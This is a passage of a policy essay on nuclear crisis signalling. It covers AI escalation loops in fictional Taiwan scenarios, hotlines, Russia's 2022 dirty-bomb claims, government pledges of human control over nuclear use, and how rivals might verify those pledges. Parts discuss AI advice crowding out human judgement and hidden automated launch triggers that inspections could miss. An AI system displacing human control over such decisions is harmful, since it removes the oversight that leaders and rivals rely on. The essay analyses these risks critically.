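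*GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink* illustrates the loop with a fictional crisis over Taiwan in 2028. An American system estimates an 82 per cent chance of Chinese missile strikes, and American forces disperse. A Chinese system then estimates a 91 per cent chance of an American strike, and the American estimate rises to 95 per cent. Johnson wrote the scenarios with the help of language models, so they show how such a loop might work but are not evidence of how often it would happen. The article also cites reports of the opposite effect in a recent crisis between India and Pakistan, where analytic tools reportedly clarified activity at Pakistani bases and made it less likely that anyone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

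Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. According to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, they think AI should complement human judgement in a nuclear crisis and never replace it. Because a machine feels neither fear nor trust, it can offer a frightened or angry leader a detached view of a rival's possible motives. They also argue, in Zatsepina's summary, that AI could work through a wider range of scenarios and help leaders understand where a rival's red lines might be. A leader who sees how a defensive alert looks to the rival may find a less alarming way to protect the country.

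Zatsepina replies that such benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. This is a good objection to any system that both governments would have to rely on, but it is weaker against private use, because a leader doesn't need the rival's permission to ask an AI how a move looks from the rival's side. Holmes and Wheeler's case depends more on whether anyone asks that question and whether the answer is accurate, which is hard to establish without ground truth. Johnson and his more hopeful colleagues could both be right about the same software, depending on whether officials use it to find alternatives or to settle on one.

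A leader also needs time to read the alternative explanations. One with too much to read may see only the first line of an assessment, which usually gives the explanation the model rates most likely.

AI advice can slow decisions. In a Taiwan crisis game that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted in 2024, players delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations, according to *GenAI and synthetic foresight at the brink*. Johnson treats the delay as a possible danger because commanders need speed. They do when missiles may already be in the air, but an official judging why a rival has moved its launchers often has hours. Messmer thinks extending decision time could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation, so spending a few hours questioning the AI's reasoning may be worthwhile.

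RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a wargame to explore concerns about machines and intent. Zatsepina cites it for the conclusion that AI can make a rival's intentions harder to interpret when events are ambiguous or moving fast. It predates the language models in the later studies, so it is mainly of historical interest. Shanahan cautions that no current simulation can capture the complexity of nuclear command in a real crisis, a limitation that applies to all of these games.

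Johnson (2026), in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, expects flexible leaders who think in probabilities to treat the same machine advice very differently from leaders committed to one doctrine. A government trying to predict how a rival will interpret its signal therefore needs to know something about both the machine and the leader who reads its report.

### A method for analysts

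Suppose a rival disperses its mobile missile launchers during a crisis. An analyst who wants a model's help could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the competing explanations before asking the model anything. Here they might be an attack, a warning and an exercise. The analyst also lists what their own side has done in the past few days, in case the rival is reacting to it.
2. Ask the model to make the best case for each explanation, and to estimate how often a state with that intention would disperse its launchers. The wording should be neutral, because language models tend to agree with their users.
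3. Repeat the question at least five times in fresh sessions, changing the order of the explanations. Ask in the analyst's language and the rival's, with the rival's own doctrine attached, and try a second model.
4. Report the range of answers and anything that changed them. Five identical answers show that the model is stable, and it may be stably wrong.
5. Name an observation that would change the judgement, say when it should be available, and work out in advance how far the judgement would move.

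Varying the language is a sensible precaution, but its value here is uncertain because Touchent tested decisions to launch, not judgements of a rival's intentions.

For the last step, suppose the analyst expects a satellite to show by the next morning whether warheads have left their storage site. The analyst thinks the warheads would have left in 90 per cent of cases if the rival is preparing an attack, 40 per cent if it is sending a warning and 5 per cent if it is holding an exercise. The starting beliefs in the table are again invented.

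| Explanation | Belief now | If warheads have left storage | If they have not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 20% | 46% | 3% |
| Warning | 50% | 51% | 50% |
| Exercise | 30% | 4% | 47% |

Writing this down the evening before makes it harder for anyone to explain away an inconvenient picture in the morning. It also exposes a gap in the plan, because an empty storage site would almost rule out an exercise but leave an attack and a warning about equally likely. The analyst should already be looking for evidence that would distinguish those two, such as whether the rival has started moving its leaders into shelters.

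## Confirming and correcting a signal through direct contact

If an analyst can't tell from satellite data alone whether dispersed launchers mean a warning or an attack, the government can ask the rival what it is doing, ask a third country, send inspectors, or wait for more evidence. The times in the table are rough estimates.

| Option | Time it needs | After a missile warning | In a crisis lasting days |
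|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival | Minutes if staff are on duty at both ends and someone has authority to answer, otherwise hours | Perhaps one question and one reply | Several exchanges |
| Ask a third party | Hours to a day | Too slow | Useful if the third party can reach the rival's leader |
| Send inspectors | A week or more | Impossible | Possible if the state that controls the site agrees |
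| Wait and watch | Minutes for a second sensor, hours for another satellite pass | Possible for a state whose forces would survive an attack | Nearly always possible |

A rival will probably deny launching an attack whether or not it has launched one, so a bare denial is weak evidence. Suppose an attacker would deny an attack 95 per cent of the time and an innocent state would always deny it. A receiver who thought an attack was 50 per cent likely before the denial should still think it about 49 per cent likely afterwards.

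Contact is more useful when the reply contains details the receiver can check, or explains something the receiver has detected but can't interpret. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in the eastern Mediterranean. President Johnson sent a message to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, explaining that American carrier aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet ships nearby could watch where the aircraft went.

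### How the existing links work

Johnson used the Washington–Moscow hotline, which the two governments had set up after the Cuban missile crisis. During that crisis, Washington took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word letter from Khrushchev, and a tougher Soviet message arrived before Washington had drafted a reply. Proposals for a direct link had failed as early as 1958, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Hotlines*. The United States tried again in December 1962, and the two sides signed an agreement the following June.

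The hotline carried text rather than speech. Messages were sent in the sender's own language, which gave both sides an exact record and left translation to the receiver's linguists. The first machines printed about 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter would have taken about 45 minutes. Each government encrypted its messages with keys on paper tape and delivered the matching tapes through its embassy in the other capital. A message that decoded into readable text had almost certainly come from someone with the matching tape.

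Governments publish little about how they authenticate callers. In general, a dedicated encrypted line shows which office sent a message, but not whether the leader approved the text. Regular tests of the line usually help the staff at each end get to know one another.

The United States and Russia also have nuclear risk reduction centres, which send each other standard notices about events such as missile tests. Steins (2025), in *Securing the Signal*, cites their daily exchanges as a model for keeping a channel working. The Week's *US, Russia restart military dialogue as treaty ends* reports that the two militaries kept a separate emergency line open throughout the war in Ukraine. In February 2026 they agreed to resume the regular high-level talks they had suspended before the invasion.

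| Link | Who uses it | What it carries | What identifies the caller | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Leaders, through duty staff | Text | Encryption and dedicated equipment | Moscow said in October 2024 that its emergency lines remained |
| US and Russian risk reduction centres | Duty officers | Notices in a fixed format | A dedicated link and daily contact | New START, which required many of the notices, expired in February 2026. A separate 1988 agreement covers missile launches. |
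| US–Russian deconfliction line | Military commanders | Warnings about nearby forces | A known line and known staff | Open in February 2026 |
| Indian–Pakistani military operations hotline | Each army's director general of military operations | Speech | A dedicated line and regular calls | Carried the call that arranged the ceasefire of 10 May 2025. Neither side has announced its closure. |
| US–Chinese defence channels | Ministers, senior commanders and officials | Speech, video and meetings | Dedicated links and appointments made in advance | In place but little used, with a new memorandum in preparation |

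India and Pakistan set up another permanent channel in 2004 to reduce the risk of accidental nuclear war. Chatham House, the London policy institute, questions how well it would work while the two governments distrust each other so much.

US channels with China have been less dependable than those with Russia. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the US House speaker visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two governments agreed to reopen it, but they have used it little since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which relays a *South China Morning Post* report.

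Contacts increased in 2026. The Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan Strait met the head of American forces in the Pacific in person for the first time. *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting* (Hai, 2026) presents the meeting as a step towards regular contact between them. In September Beijing announced that the two governments would finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication. Defence officials discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and later that month the two militaries held talks in Shanghai on safety at sea and in the air (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). None of this shows that a senior Chinese officer would answer an unscheduled call in a crisis.

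### Russia's "dirty bomb" allegations

In October 2022 Russian leaders used direct calls to make an allegation that Western governments considered false. Ukraine's advance in the south threatened to trap about 25,000 Russian troops on the west bank of the Dnipro. On 23 October Russian state media reported that Ukraine had nearly finished a dirty bomb, an ordinary explosive that scatters radioactive material, and planned to blame Russia for the blast. The reports named a uranium-processing plant in the Dnipropetrovsk region and a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, according to The Bell's *Heightened false-flag fears*.

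The defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, phoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts the same day. The United States, Britain and France quickly rejected the claim in public and warned Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation. On 24 October Russia's most senior general phoned his American and British counterparts, and another general said Ukraine's work on a dirty bomb was in its "final stage" (The Moscow Times, *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'*, 2022). Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, replied that the accusation was a sign that Russia was planning such an attack itself (Reuters, *Russia takes Ukraine 'dirty bomb' warning to U.N. as Kherson braces*).

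Shoigu phoned the Indian and Chinese defence ministers on 26 October. India's minister told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons. The next day Putin said that Russia had no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. The warnings stopped abruptly after 28 October, according to *Six Days in October*, a day-by-day account by the Washington think tank CSIS.

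Meanwhile Ukraine had offered to open two nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate (The Daily Signal, *Russia's Dirty Bomb Claim Is a Dirty Lie*, 2022). The inspectors found no evidence for the allegation (fact-checking page, *The 'Dirty Bomb' and 'Ukraine's Nuclear Weapons'*). The agency announced this on 3 November, 11 days after Shoigu's first calls. The warnings had stopped by then, so the findings can't explain why they ended, though Ukraine's invitation may have made the claim harder to maintain.

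| Question | What the calls settled | What the inspection settled |
|---|---|---|
| Did the allegation come from the Russian government? | It did | Nothing |
| Would Western governments accept it? | They would not | Nothing |
| Was Ukraine making a dirty bomb at the sites that Russia named? | Nothing, because each government denied the other's account | Inspectors found no sign of it |
| Could Ukraine have been making one elsewhere? | Nothing | Very little |
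| Why did Russia make the allegation? | Nothing | Nothing |

Inspecting the named sites couldn't fully disprove the allegation, because someone could build a dirty bomb with radioactive material from a hospital or factory. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Ukraine had a dirty-bomb programme, and a 60 per cent chance that inspectors would find traces of it at those sites if it did. If the inspectors found nothing, the chance of a programme would fall to about 4 per cent. The inspections also didn't stop Russia from making similar claims. In February 2026 a Russian intelligence service accused Britain and France of considering giving Ukraine nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims* (2026).

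Routine notification worked better that week. On 26 October Russia held its annual nuclear exercise, which included launches of a land-based missile and a submarine-launched one. It had notified Washington in advance, as New START required, so the launches did not come as a surprise during the crisis.

### Competing explanations

Polina Sinovets, a Ukrainian nuclear policy researcher, thinks the episode brought the world very close to a second Cuban missile crisis, according to a summary by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). By Drollette's account of her article, Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify a possible nuclear strike in advance, aiming to intimidate Ukraine and its allies so that the Russian troops leaving Kherson could cross the river safely.

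Other analysts saw different motives. The Institute for the Study of War (2022) thought Shoigu probably wanted to slow or stop Western military aid, and perhaps to weaken NATO. AFP's *Analysts say Moscow's 'dirty bomb' claims just a diversion* (2022) reported suspicions that the claims were another attempt to frighten Ukraine's backers, or a distraction.

CSIS considers five explanations for Russia's "dirty bomb" claim: preparation for nuclear use, a coercive threat, a sincere belief, a message to the Russian public, and a distraction. It finds a coercive threat less convincing than preparation for nuclear use or sincere belief, because Russia made no clear demand and American officials saw no unusual movement of its nuclear forces. But the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's "dirty bomb" disinformation, annotated* points out that nobody with technical knowledge seems to have drafted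 Russia's letter to the UN. A government that truly feared a radiological attack would probably have asked its experts to write the warning.

Sinovets's explanation fits the danger to the Russian troops, but it fits the timing less well, because Russia didn't complete its withdrawal from Kherson city until 9 November, 12 days after the last warning. Moscow may have decided by the time the warnings stopped that its troops would escape. Pressure from India and China may also have helped, and American officials later said it had helped deter nuclear use. The public evidence can't settle the question, and Biden admitted on 25 October that he didn't know whether Russia was preparing a false-flag attack.

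During the crisis, Washington relied almost entirely on statements and private diplomacy, and avoided bomber flights or alerts that a frightened Russian leadership could have mistaken for preparations to attack. This was sensible because it carried little risk under any of several plausible explanations.

### When contact fails

The calls in October 2022 were authentic, so better authentication wouldn't have helped. Repeated misuse can also make a line less useful for real warnings. American and Russian officers in Syria originally used their line to keep their forces apart, but Steins writes that Russia began to use it for vague threats. Before one attack, Russia warned the Americans to leave a position, and the Americans answered that they were staying. Russia misjudged their intent, attacked anyway, and suffered dozens of casualties.

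A rival may also refuse to answer. China didn't respond after the United States found a Chinese surveillance balloon over its territory in 2023. During the 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan, the Indian prime minister didn't take a call from his Pakistani counterpart, apparently for domestic political reasons. Officers may stay silent because nobody has authorised them to speak.

As with missing reports, silence on a hotline is stronger evidence of a planned attack when the line normally works. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival is preparing an attack. A rival preparing an attack would answer 30 per cent of calls, and a rival with no such plan would answer 60 per cent. An unanswered call then raises the estimated chance of an attack to 16 per cent. If regular practice has raised the second rate to 95 per cent and the first is still 30 per cent, an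 unanswered call raises the estimate to 61 per cent. A broken cable could then cause serious alarm, so the two sides need a spare route and an agreed way to report faults.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise in Geneva in which diplomats and technical experts played four fictional nuclear states whose communications failed after damage to undersea cables. As more systems broke down, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from technical faults. They tried social media and public speeches instead, but these created more distrust. Intermediaries could help authenticate messages but caused delays. The findings are preliminary and come from an organisation promoting a new hotline.

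Cloned voices are most dangerous on ordinary phone and video calls. A Russian prankster called Poland's then president, Andrzej Duda, in the voice of the UN secretary-general. The institute counts the call as a deepfake, although a good human mimic could have done the same. Duda's staff could have hung up and called the UN on a number they already had. This check works against any impersonator who doesn't control the real office's phone system.

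Steins proposes adding fingerprint, iris, face or voice checks to crisis devices, along with preset codes for messages such as "No launch detected". He rates iris scans as more secure than voiceprints and harder to misuse. Voiceprints seem a poor choice against cloned voices. The receiver would also have to trust that the sender's device had run the check and reported the true result. Preset codes help because software can't soften them in translation.

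Most other messages need translation, which can change the force of a threat. In 1945, Japan's prime minister answered the Allied surrender terms with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean "no comment" or "treat with silent contempt". The Americans took the harsher meaning, though Chatham House notes that the effect of this reading on their decisions is unclear. In the 2000s, poor translations and unreliable news stories led some American analysts to think that China had secretly changed its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

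Machine translation is much better now but can still miss what a phrase implies. The official Chinese newspaper *People's Daily* used a phrase meaning roughly "do not say we did not warn you" before China's wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. A literal translation is accurate but leaves out this history. A language model could explain the phrase if someone asked, but a leader who reads only a summary won't know to ask.

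Chatham House suggests that after a meeting each side should write down what it thinks the two sides decided, to expose misunderstandings. Governments could check written warnings in a similar way, by restating them in their own words and asking the sender to confirm the meaning.

### Proposals for better links

The nine states with nuclear weapons form 36 pairs. The European Leadership Network has counted nearly a dozen hotlines, and some of these states have no direct link with one another at any level. The Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) describes CATALINK, a proposed system that would connect all nine and supplement the existing lines.

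A leader would type a message on a simple device called the Puck. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route, and a network using several radio frequencies would relay the message around damaged cables or satellites. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) says messages would arrive "in minutes". The code is public and each state would use its own suppliers, so no state would have to trust hardware made by a rival.

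CATALINK would help with jamming, forged messages and missing links, but it couldn't make a leader answer or tell the truth. Its messages would take minutes to arrive, which is fast enough for most crises but leaves little time for a reply after a missile warning. Six years after it was proposed, the project has Swiss and German support, but nuclear-armed states still need to adopt it.

In November 2026 the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration. Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports that Xi also called for open channels and early consultation. According to Steins, China's position in 2023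 was that better communication should come only after broader security conditions improved. A joint test of a three-way text link would be an easy way to find out whether China's position has changed.

Fabricated videos spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but the two countries have no joint procedure for handling suspected fakes, according to Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia*. The article proposes a hotline for reporting suspected deepfakes, joint fact-checking and shared detection software. Sharing the software would be risky because either side could use it to test and improve its own forgeries. Joint fact-checkers would struggle to agree during a war.

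Under a simpler procedure, either government could send the other a copy of a suspicious statement or video and ask whether it was genuine. The other would have to send a signed answer within, say, 15 minutes. A denial would be fairly credible if the statement was a threat, because a government that wanted to frighten its rival would undo the effect by disowning the threat. A denial would be much less credible for a video of missiles being fuelled, since a government preparing an attack would deny that too.

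### Correcting an accidental movement

In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. India publicly admitted the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had announced the missile's arrival. A message soon after the launch would have given Pakistan an explanation to check while the evidence was fresh.

Suppose six mobile missile launchers leave their base at 13:40 because an exercise order went to the wrong unit. Their government could correct the mistake in the following exchange.

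| Message | Text | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| 14:05, from the government that made the mistake | "Six missile launchers left our northern base at 13:40. We sent an exercise order to the wrong unit. We have given no order to launch. The six will return by 17:00. No others will leave before then." | Satellites can check the number, location and return of the launchers. They can't confirm the cause or the absence of a launch order. |
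| 14:20, from the rival | "We understand that six launchers will return by 17:00 and that no others will leave. We count nine large vehicles. What are the other three?" | The first government can see that its rival has understood the promise, and what still worries it. |
| 14:35, from the government that made the mistake | "The other three carry fuel and guards. They will park in the open, 500 metres from the launchers, until 15:30." | Satellites can check whether the three vehicles separate from the launchers, and whether their size and shape fit the explanation. |

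Short sentences with one fact each are easier to translate and harder to distort in a summary. The rival may be reluctant to ask its question, because asking would reveal something about what its satellites can see.

The launchers' return by the promised time would be the strongest evidence that the movement was a mistake. Suppose the rival initially sees a 20 per cent chance that they are preparing an attack. It expects a 10 per cent chance of an on-time return if they are, and a 90 per cent chance if the movement was a mistake. An on-time return would then lower its estimate that they are preparing an attack to about 3 per cent, but a missed deadline would raise it to about 69 per cent. Even a vehicle breakdown could look like proof of bad faith. The government should therefore promise a time that it is almost certain to meet, and explain any delay before the deadline passes.

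## Showing a rival that humans control nuclear use

A rival can use satellites to check whether missile launchers return to base on time, but not whether a human would decide to fire them. Several nuclear-armed governments have promised that no machine will make that decision. A rival that believes the promise has less reason to fear a launch by faulty software, and so less reason to keep its own forces ready to fire at the first warning.

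### Who has promised what

Some of the promises use the phrase "human in the loop". Under a definition the US Defense Department adopted in 2012, a human is in the loop if a weapon can engage only targets that an operator has selected and authorised. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to approve what it does. The table draws on *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a list of official statements last reviewed in July 2026 by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group.

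| Government | Date | Promise | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever AI its strategic systems use | Control in general |
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "Human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
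| United States and China | November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The decision |
| US Congress | Defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Execution |
| China | November 2025 | Humans take ultimate responsibility, and all relevant weapons systems stay under human control | Weapons in general |
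| India | February 2026 | Nuclear decisions will remain under human control | The decision |
| Russia | 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Control in general |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | Information, decision and execution |

Pakistan has also said it supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. The list contains no promise from Israel or North Korea.

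The joint Western promise of 2022 is among the broadest because it covers the information behind a decision. If an AI system wrote the only assessment that a president read before ordering a strike, that would probably break the promise, although "involvement" has no agreed definition. The same use of AI would be consistent with what Biden and Xi said.

Section 1638 covers what happens after the president decides. "Positive human actions" presumably means that someone has to do something, such as turn a key, before a missile launches, and that failing to stop a machine isn't enough. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be hard to reconcile with this. But the section is a statement of policy, so it guides officials without creating an offence.

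Russia's position is less clear. In December 2024 it called human control an important constraint on military AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define them. Russia is right that no agreed definitions exist, but leaving such terms out also lets it decide for itself what counts as control.

Biden and Xi's short statement said that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms. The official Chinese summary matched the White House's account on this point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before.

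### Votes and talks in 2025 and 2026

Some of these governments have been less willing to accept similar wording when others propose it. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it. China, India and Pakistan did not.

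Three of the opponents had promised something close to this in 2022. Their promise covers only actions critical to a decision on nuclear use, while the resolution covers whole command systems and describes its demand as an interim measure until all nuclear weapons are eliminated, so a government could keep the promise and still object to the resolution. But the votes make it harder for other states to tell how far they can rely on the promise.

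The next attempt came at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which five recognised nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament and other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons. An early draft of the final document called for effective human control of nuclear weapons at all times. Many states supported this, and several wanted an explicit duty to keep decisions to use the weapons under human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*.

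On 21 May the conference president circulated a new draft without any of this language. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), the draft instead had only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. Russia had called the reference to human control unnecessary. The conference then ended without an agreed document, as the previous two had, so the weaker wording was not adopted either.

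Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT’s Ownership Crisis*, conclude that nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for future negotiations. That is possible, but the public evidence fits other explanations equally well. Russia may not want non-nuclear states to set rules for its command system, and the other nuclear powers had little reason to defend a sentence in a document that was already failing.

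Washington and Beijing have also discussed military AI more broadly. At a summit in September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another round of talks on AI risks by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions.

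This understanding is broader than the 2024 one but vaguer, and neither government's public account of it mentions nuclear weapons. Bessent described an agreement, but according to China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries work together to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored.

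On 4 December the 75 members of a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine had stayed away from the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

### Why the promise is hard to check

A government that has secretly automated its launch decision can make the same promise of human control as one that hasn't. Automation can help coerce a rival only if the rival knows about it, but a government that wants assured retaliation might well keep it secret, as Moscow did with Perimeter.

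Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a government has secretly automated nuclear use. A government that had not done so would promise human control with 95 per cent probability, and one that had would make the same promise with 85 per cent probability, since lying carries almost no penalty. The promise would lower the rival's estimate only to 9 per cent. A refusal to promise would raise it to 25 per cent, so the rival would learn more from a refusal than from a promise.

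Inspection would be difficult because the government would have to prove that no hidden trigger exists. It would have to open every system through which a launch order could pass. The American command network has over 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. If one of 200 components contained a hidden trigger, inspectors who examined 50 at random would have a one in four chance of examining that component, and might not recognise the trigger if they did.

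Operators could still change the software after the inspectors left, and opening the systems to inspection would expose weaknesses. An enemy that knew how the warning software recognised an attack could design one that the software wouldn't recognise. It could also target the leader's successors if it knew who they were.

A government can also technically keep its promise while the human's decision comes to matter very little. Suppose one AI system sorts the sensor data, another writes the assessment, and a third offers the president three responses, none of which is to wait. The president picks one, so a human has made the decision. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that such menus may leave out solutions a person would have thought of. The Federation of American Scientists describes how people who defer to a machine can gradually go from making decisions to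 watching the machine make them, even if the official procedure stays the same.

To help show that humans control nuclear use, a government could plant wrong AI recommendations in drills and count how many its officers reject. The rate at which officers approve recommendations wouldn't show this, because they should often approve the recommendations of a good system. The government could publish the number rejected without revealing any code, but its rival would have to take the figure on trust.

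### Raising the cost of cheating

The options in the table run roughly from the least intrusive to the most. The entries on cost and secrecy are judgements.

| Measure | Cost of cheating | Secrets exposed | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published doctrine and law | Low for doctrine. Higher for law, because officials may object or leak. | Almost none | Yes, as in the first table |
| Exchanged descriptions of procedures | Moderate, because the rival can compare them with its own intelligence | Some, especially about who can authorise a launch | Only in outline, in national reports to the NPT conference |
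| Joint exercises | Moderate, because staff would have to rehearse a false procedure convincingly | Reaction times and habits | Not publicly for launch decisions. American and Russian officers have watched warning data together. |
| Fail-safe reviews | High if the reviewers are independent | Few abroad, because the reviewers are the state's own cleared experts | Yes, in the United States |
| Outside observation of drills | Moderate, because a state can stage a drill | Many | For conventional exercises in Europe, but not publicly for nuclear launch drills |
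| Technical checks | Potentially the highest | The most, unless the check is very narrow | For missiles, but not publicly for launch software |

Exchanging descriptions of how humans control nuclear use would be an easy next step, but the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear powers on how to put the human-control principle into practice. The May draft at the NPT conference would have given each of the five recognised nuclear powers a session on its national report, and other members would have sent questions in advance. They could have asked what "decisive role" means in Russia's report, or which actions Washington considers critical to informing a decision.

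The closest precedent for working side by side is from the end of 1999, when Russian officers joined Americans at an air force base in Colorado to watch missile-warning data in case the millennium bug caused a false alarm. The two governments agreed the next year to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never did. In a similar arrangement for AI, officers from both sides could work through the same invented warning and explain what they would check before telling their leaders. They could do this on a training copy of the software, without revealing anything about the real system.

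Fail-safe reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The US defence secretary commissioned one in 1990, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal 2022. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues that every nuclear-armed state now needs reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behaved largely as intended and that engineers could test them adequately. Williams thinks these assumptions may no longer hold.

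A review is useful even if no rival believes it, because it may find a fault. It can also be a better signal than a bare promise. Suppose an honest government would publish a convincing summary 60 per cent of the time, and one that had secretly automated nuclear use would do so only 20 per cent of the time, because its reviewers might refuse to sign. The summary would lower the rival's estimate of secret automation from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent. In a country where reviewers can't safely refuse, the two rates would be much closer and the summary would barely change the rival's estimate. Repeating the review every few years adds an installment cost.

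Technical checks have worked well for physical weapons. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. This answered one narrow question with little disruption. Fujimoto and Benz find nothing comparable for AI, because methods for working out what a neural network has learned aren't yet good enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

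Inspectors could compare a hash of the launch software with the hash they recorded on an earlier visit. A match would show that nobody had altered that copy, but not that the missiles were connected to the computer running it. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. If the firebreaks were also software, a rival would have the same difficulty checking them. It would be easier to inspect a physical gap, such as a switch that a person has to close by hand before a launch signal can reach the missile. Rewiring also takes longer than changing a setting, so the inspection result would stay valid longer.

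### Using AI to check limits on weapons

AI could do more to verify limits on weapons, because satellites can photograph them. Image-recognition software can count silos, bombers parked in the open, submarines at a pier and large mobile launchers outside their garages. It can also compare pictures taken over months and flag new construction. In 2021 American researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen in China. The images did not show how many of the silos would hold a missile.

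Analysts can allow for random mistakes if engineers have measured how often they occur. Suppose a treaty allows 700 launchers and a model detects 95 per cent of those in the open, missing the others at random. It will usually count between about 653 and 677 for a state that has exactly 700, and between about 701 and 724 for a state that has 750. An analyst can tell the two states apart even though both counts are too low. But if the second state hides its 50 extra launchers in tunnels, both counts will usually fall in the same range.

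Searching a whole country for undeclared launchers is harder than counting launchers at known bases. Suppose a model scans a million image squares, ten of which contain an undeclared launcher. If it detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags one empty square in 1,000, it will produce nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. This still helps analysts greatly, because they can examine about 1,000 squares instead of a million, but an alert does not justify accusing anyone of cheating.

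Satellite images can't show how many warheads a missile carries, or how many more are in storage. Other sensors, such as radiation detectors at a gate or radar that works through cloud, would fill some of the gaps. But a radiation detector generally has to be close to the weapon, which requires the other side's permission.

Two rivals that each used their own software might argue over whose count was right. They could try to build a model that both trust:

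1. They choose a narrow task, such as counting bombers at declared bases, and use images that both can buy.
2. Each supplies pictures of its own bases with the true numbers, and keeps a second set secret for testing.
3. They train the model together on agreed data, and record a hash of the finished file so that each can confirm it is using the same one.
4. Each runs the model on its own computers, and analysts from both sides examine any count that differs from the declared number.
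5. They agree in advance that a mismatch leads to a question or a visit, and is not proof of a violation.

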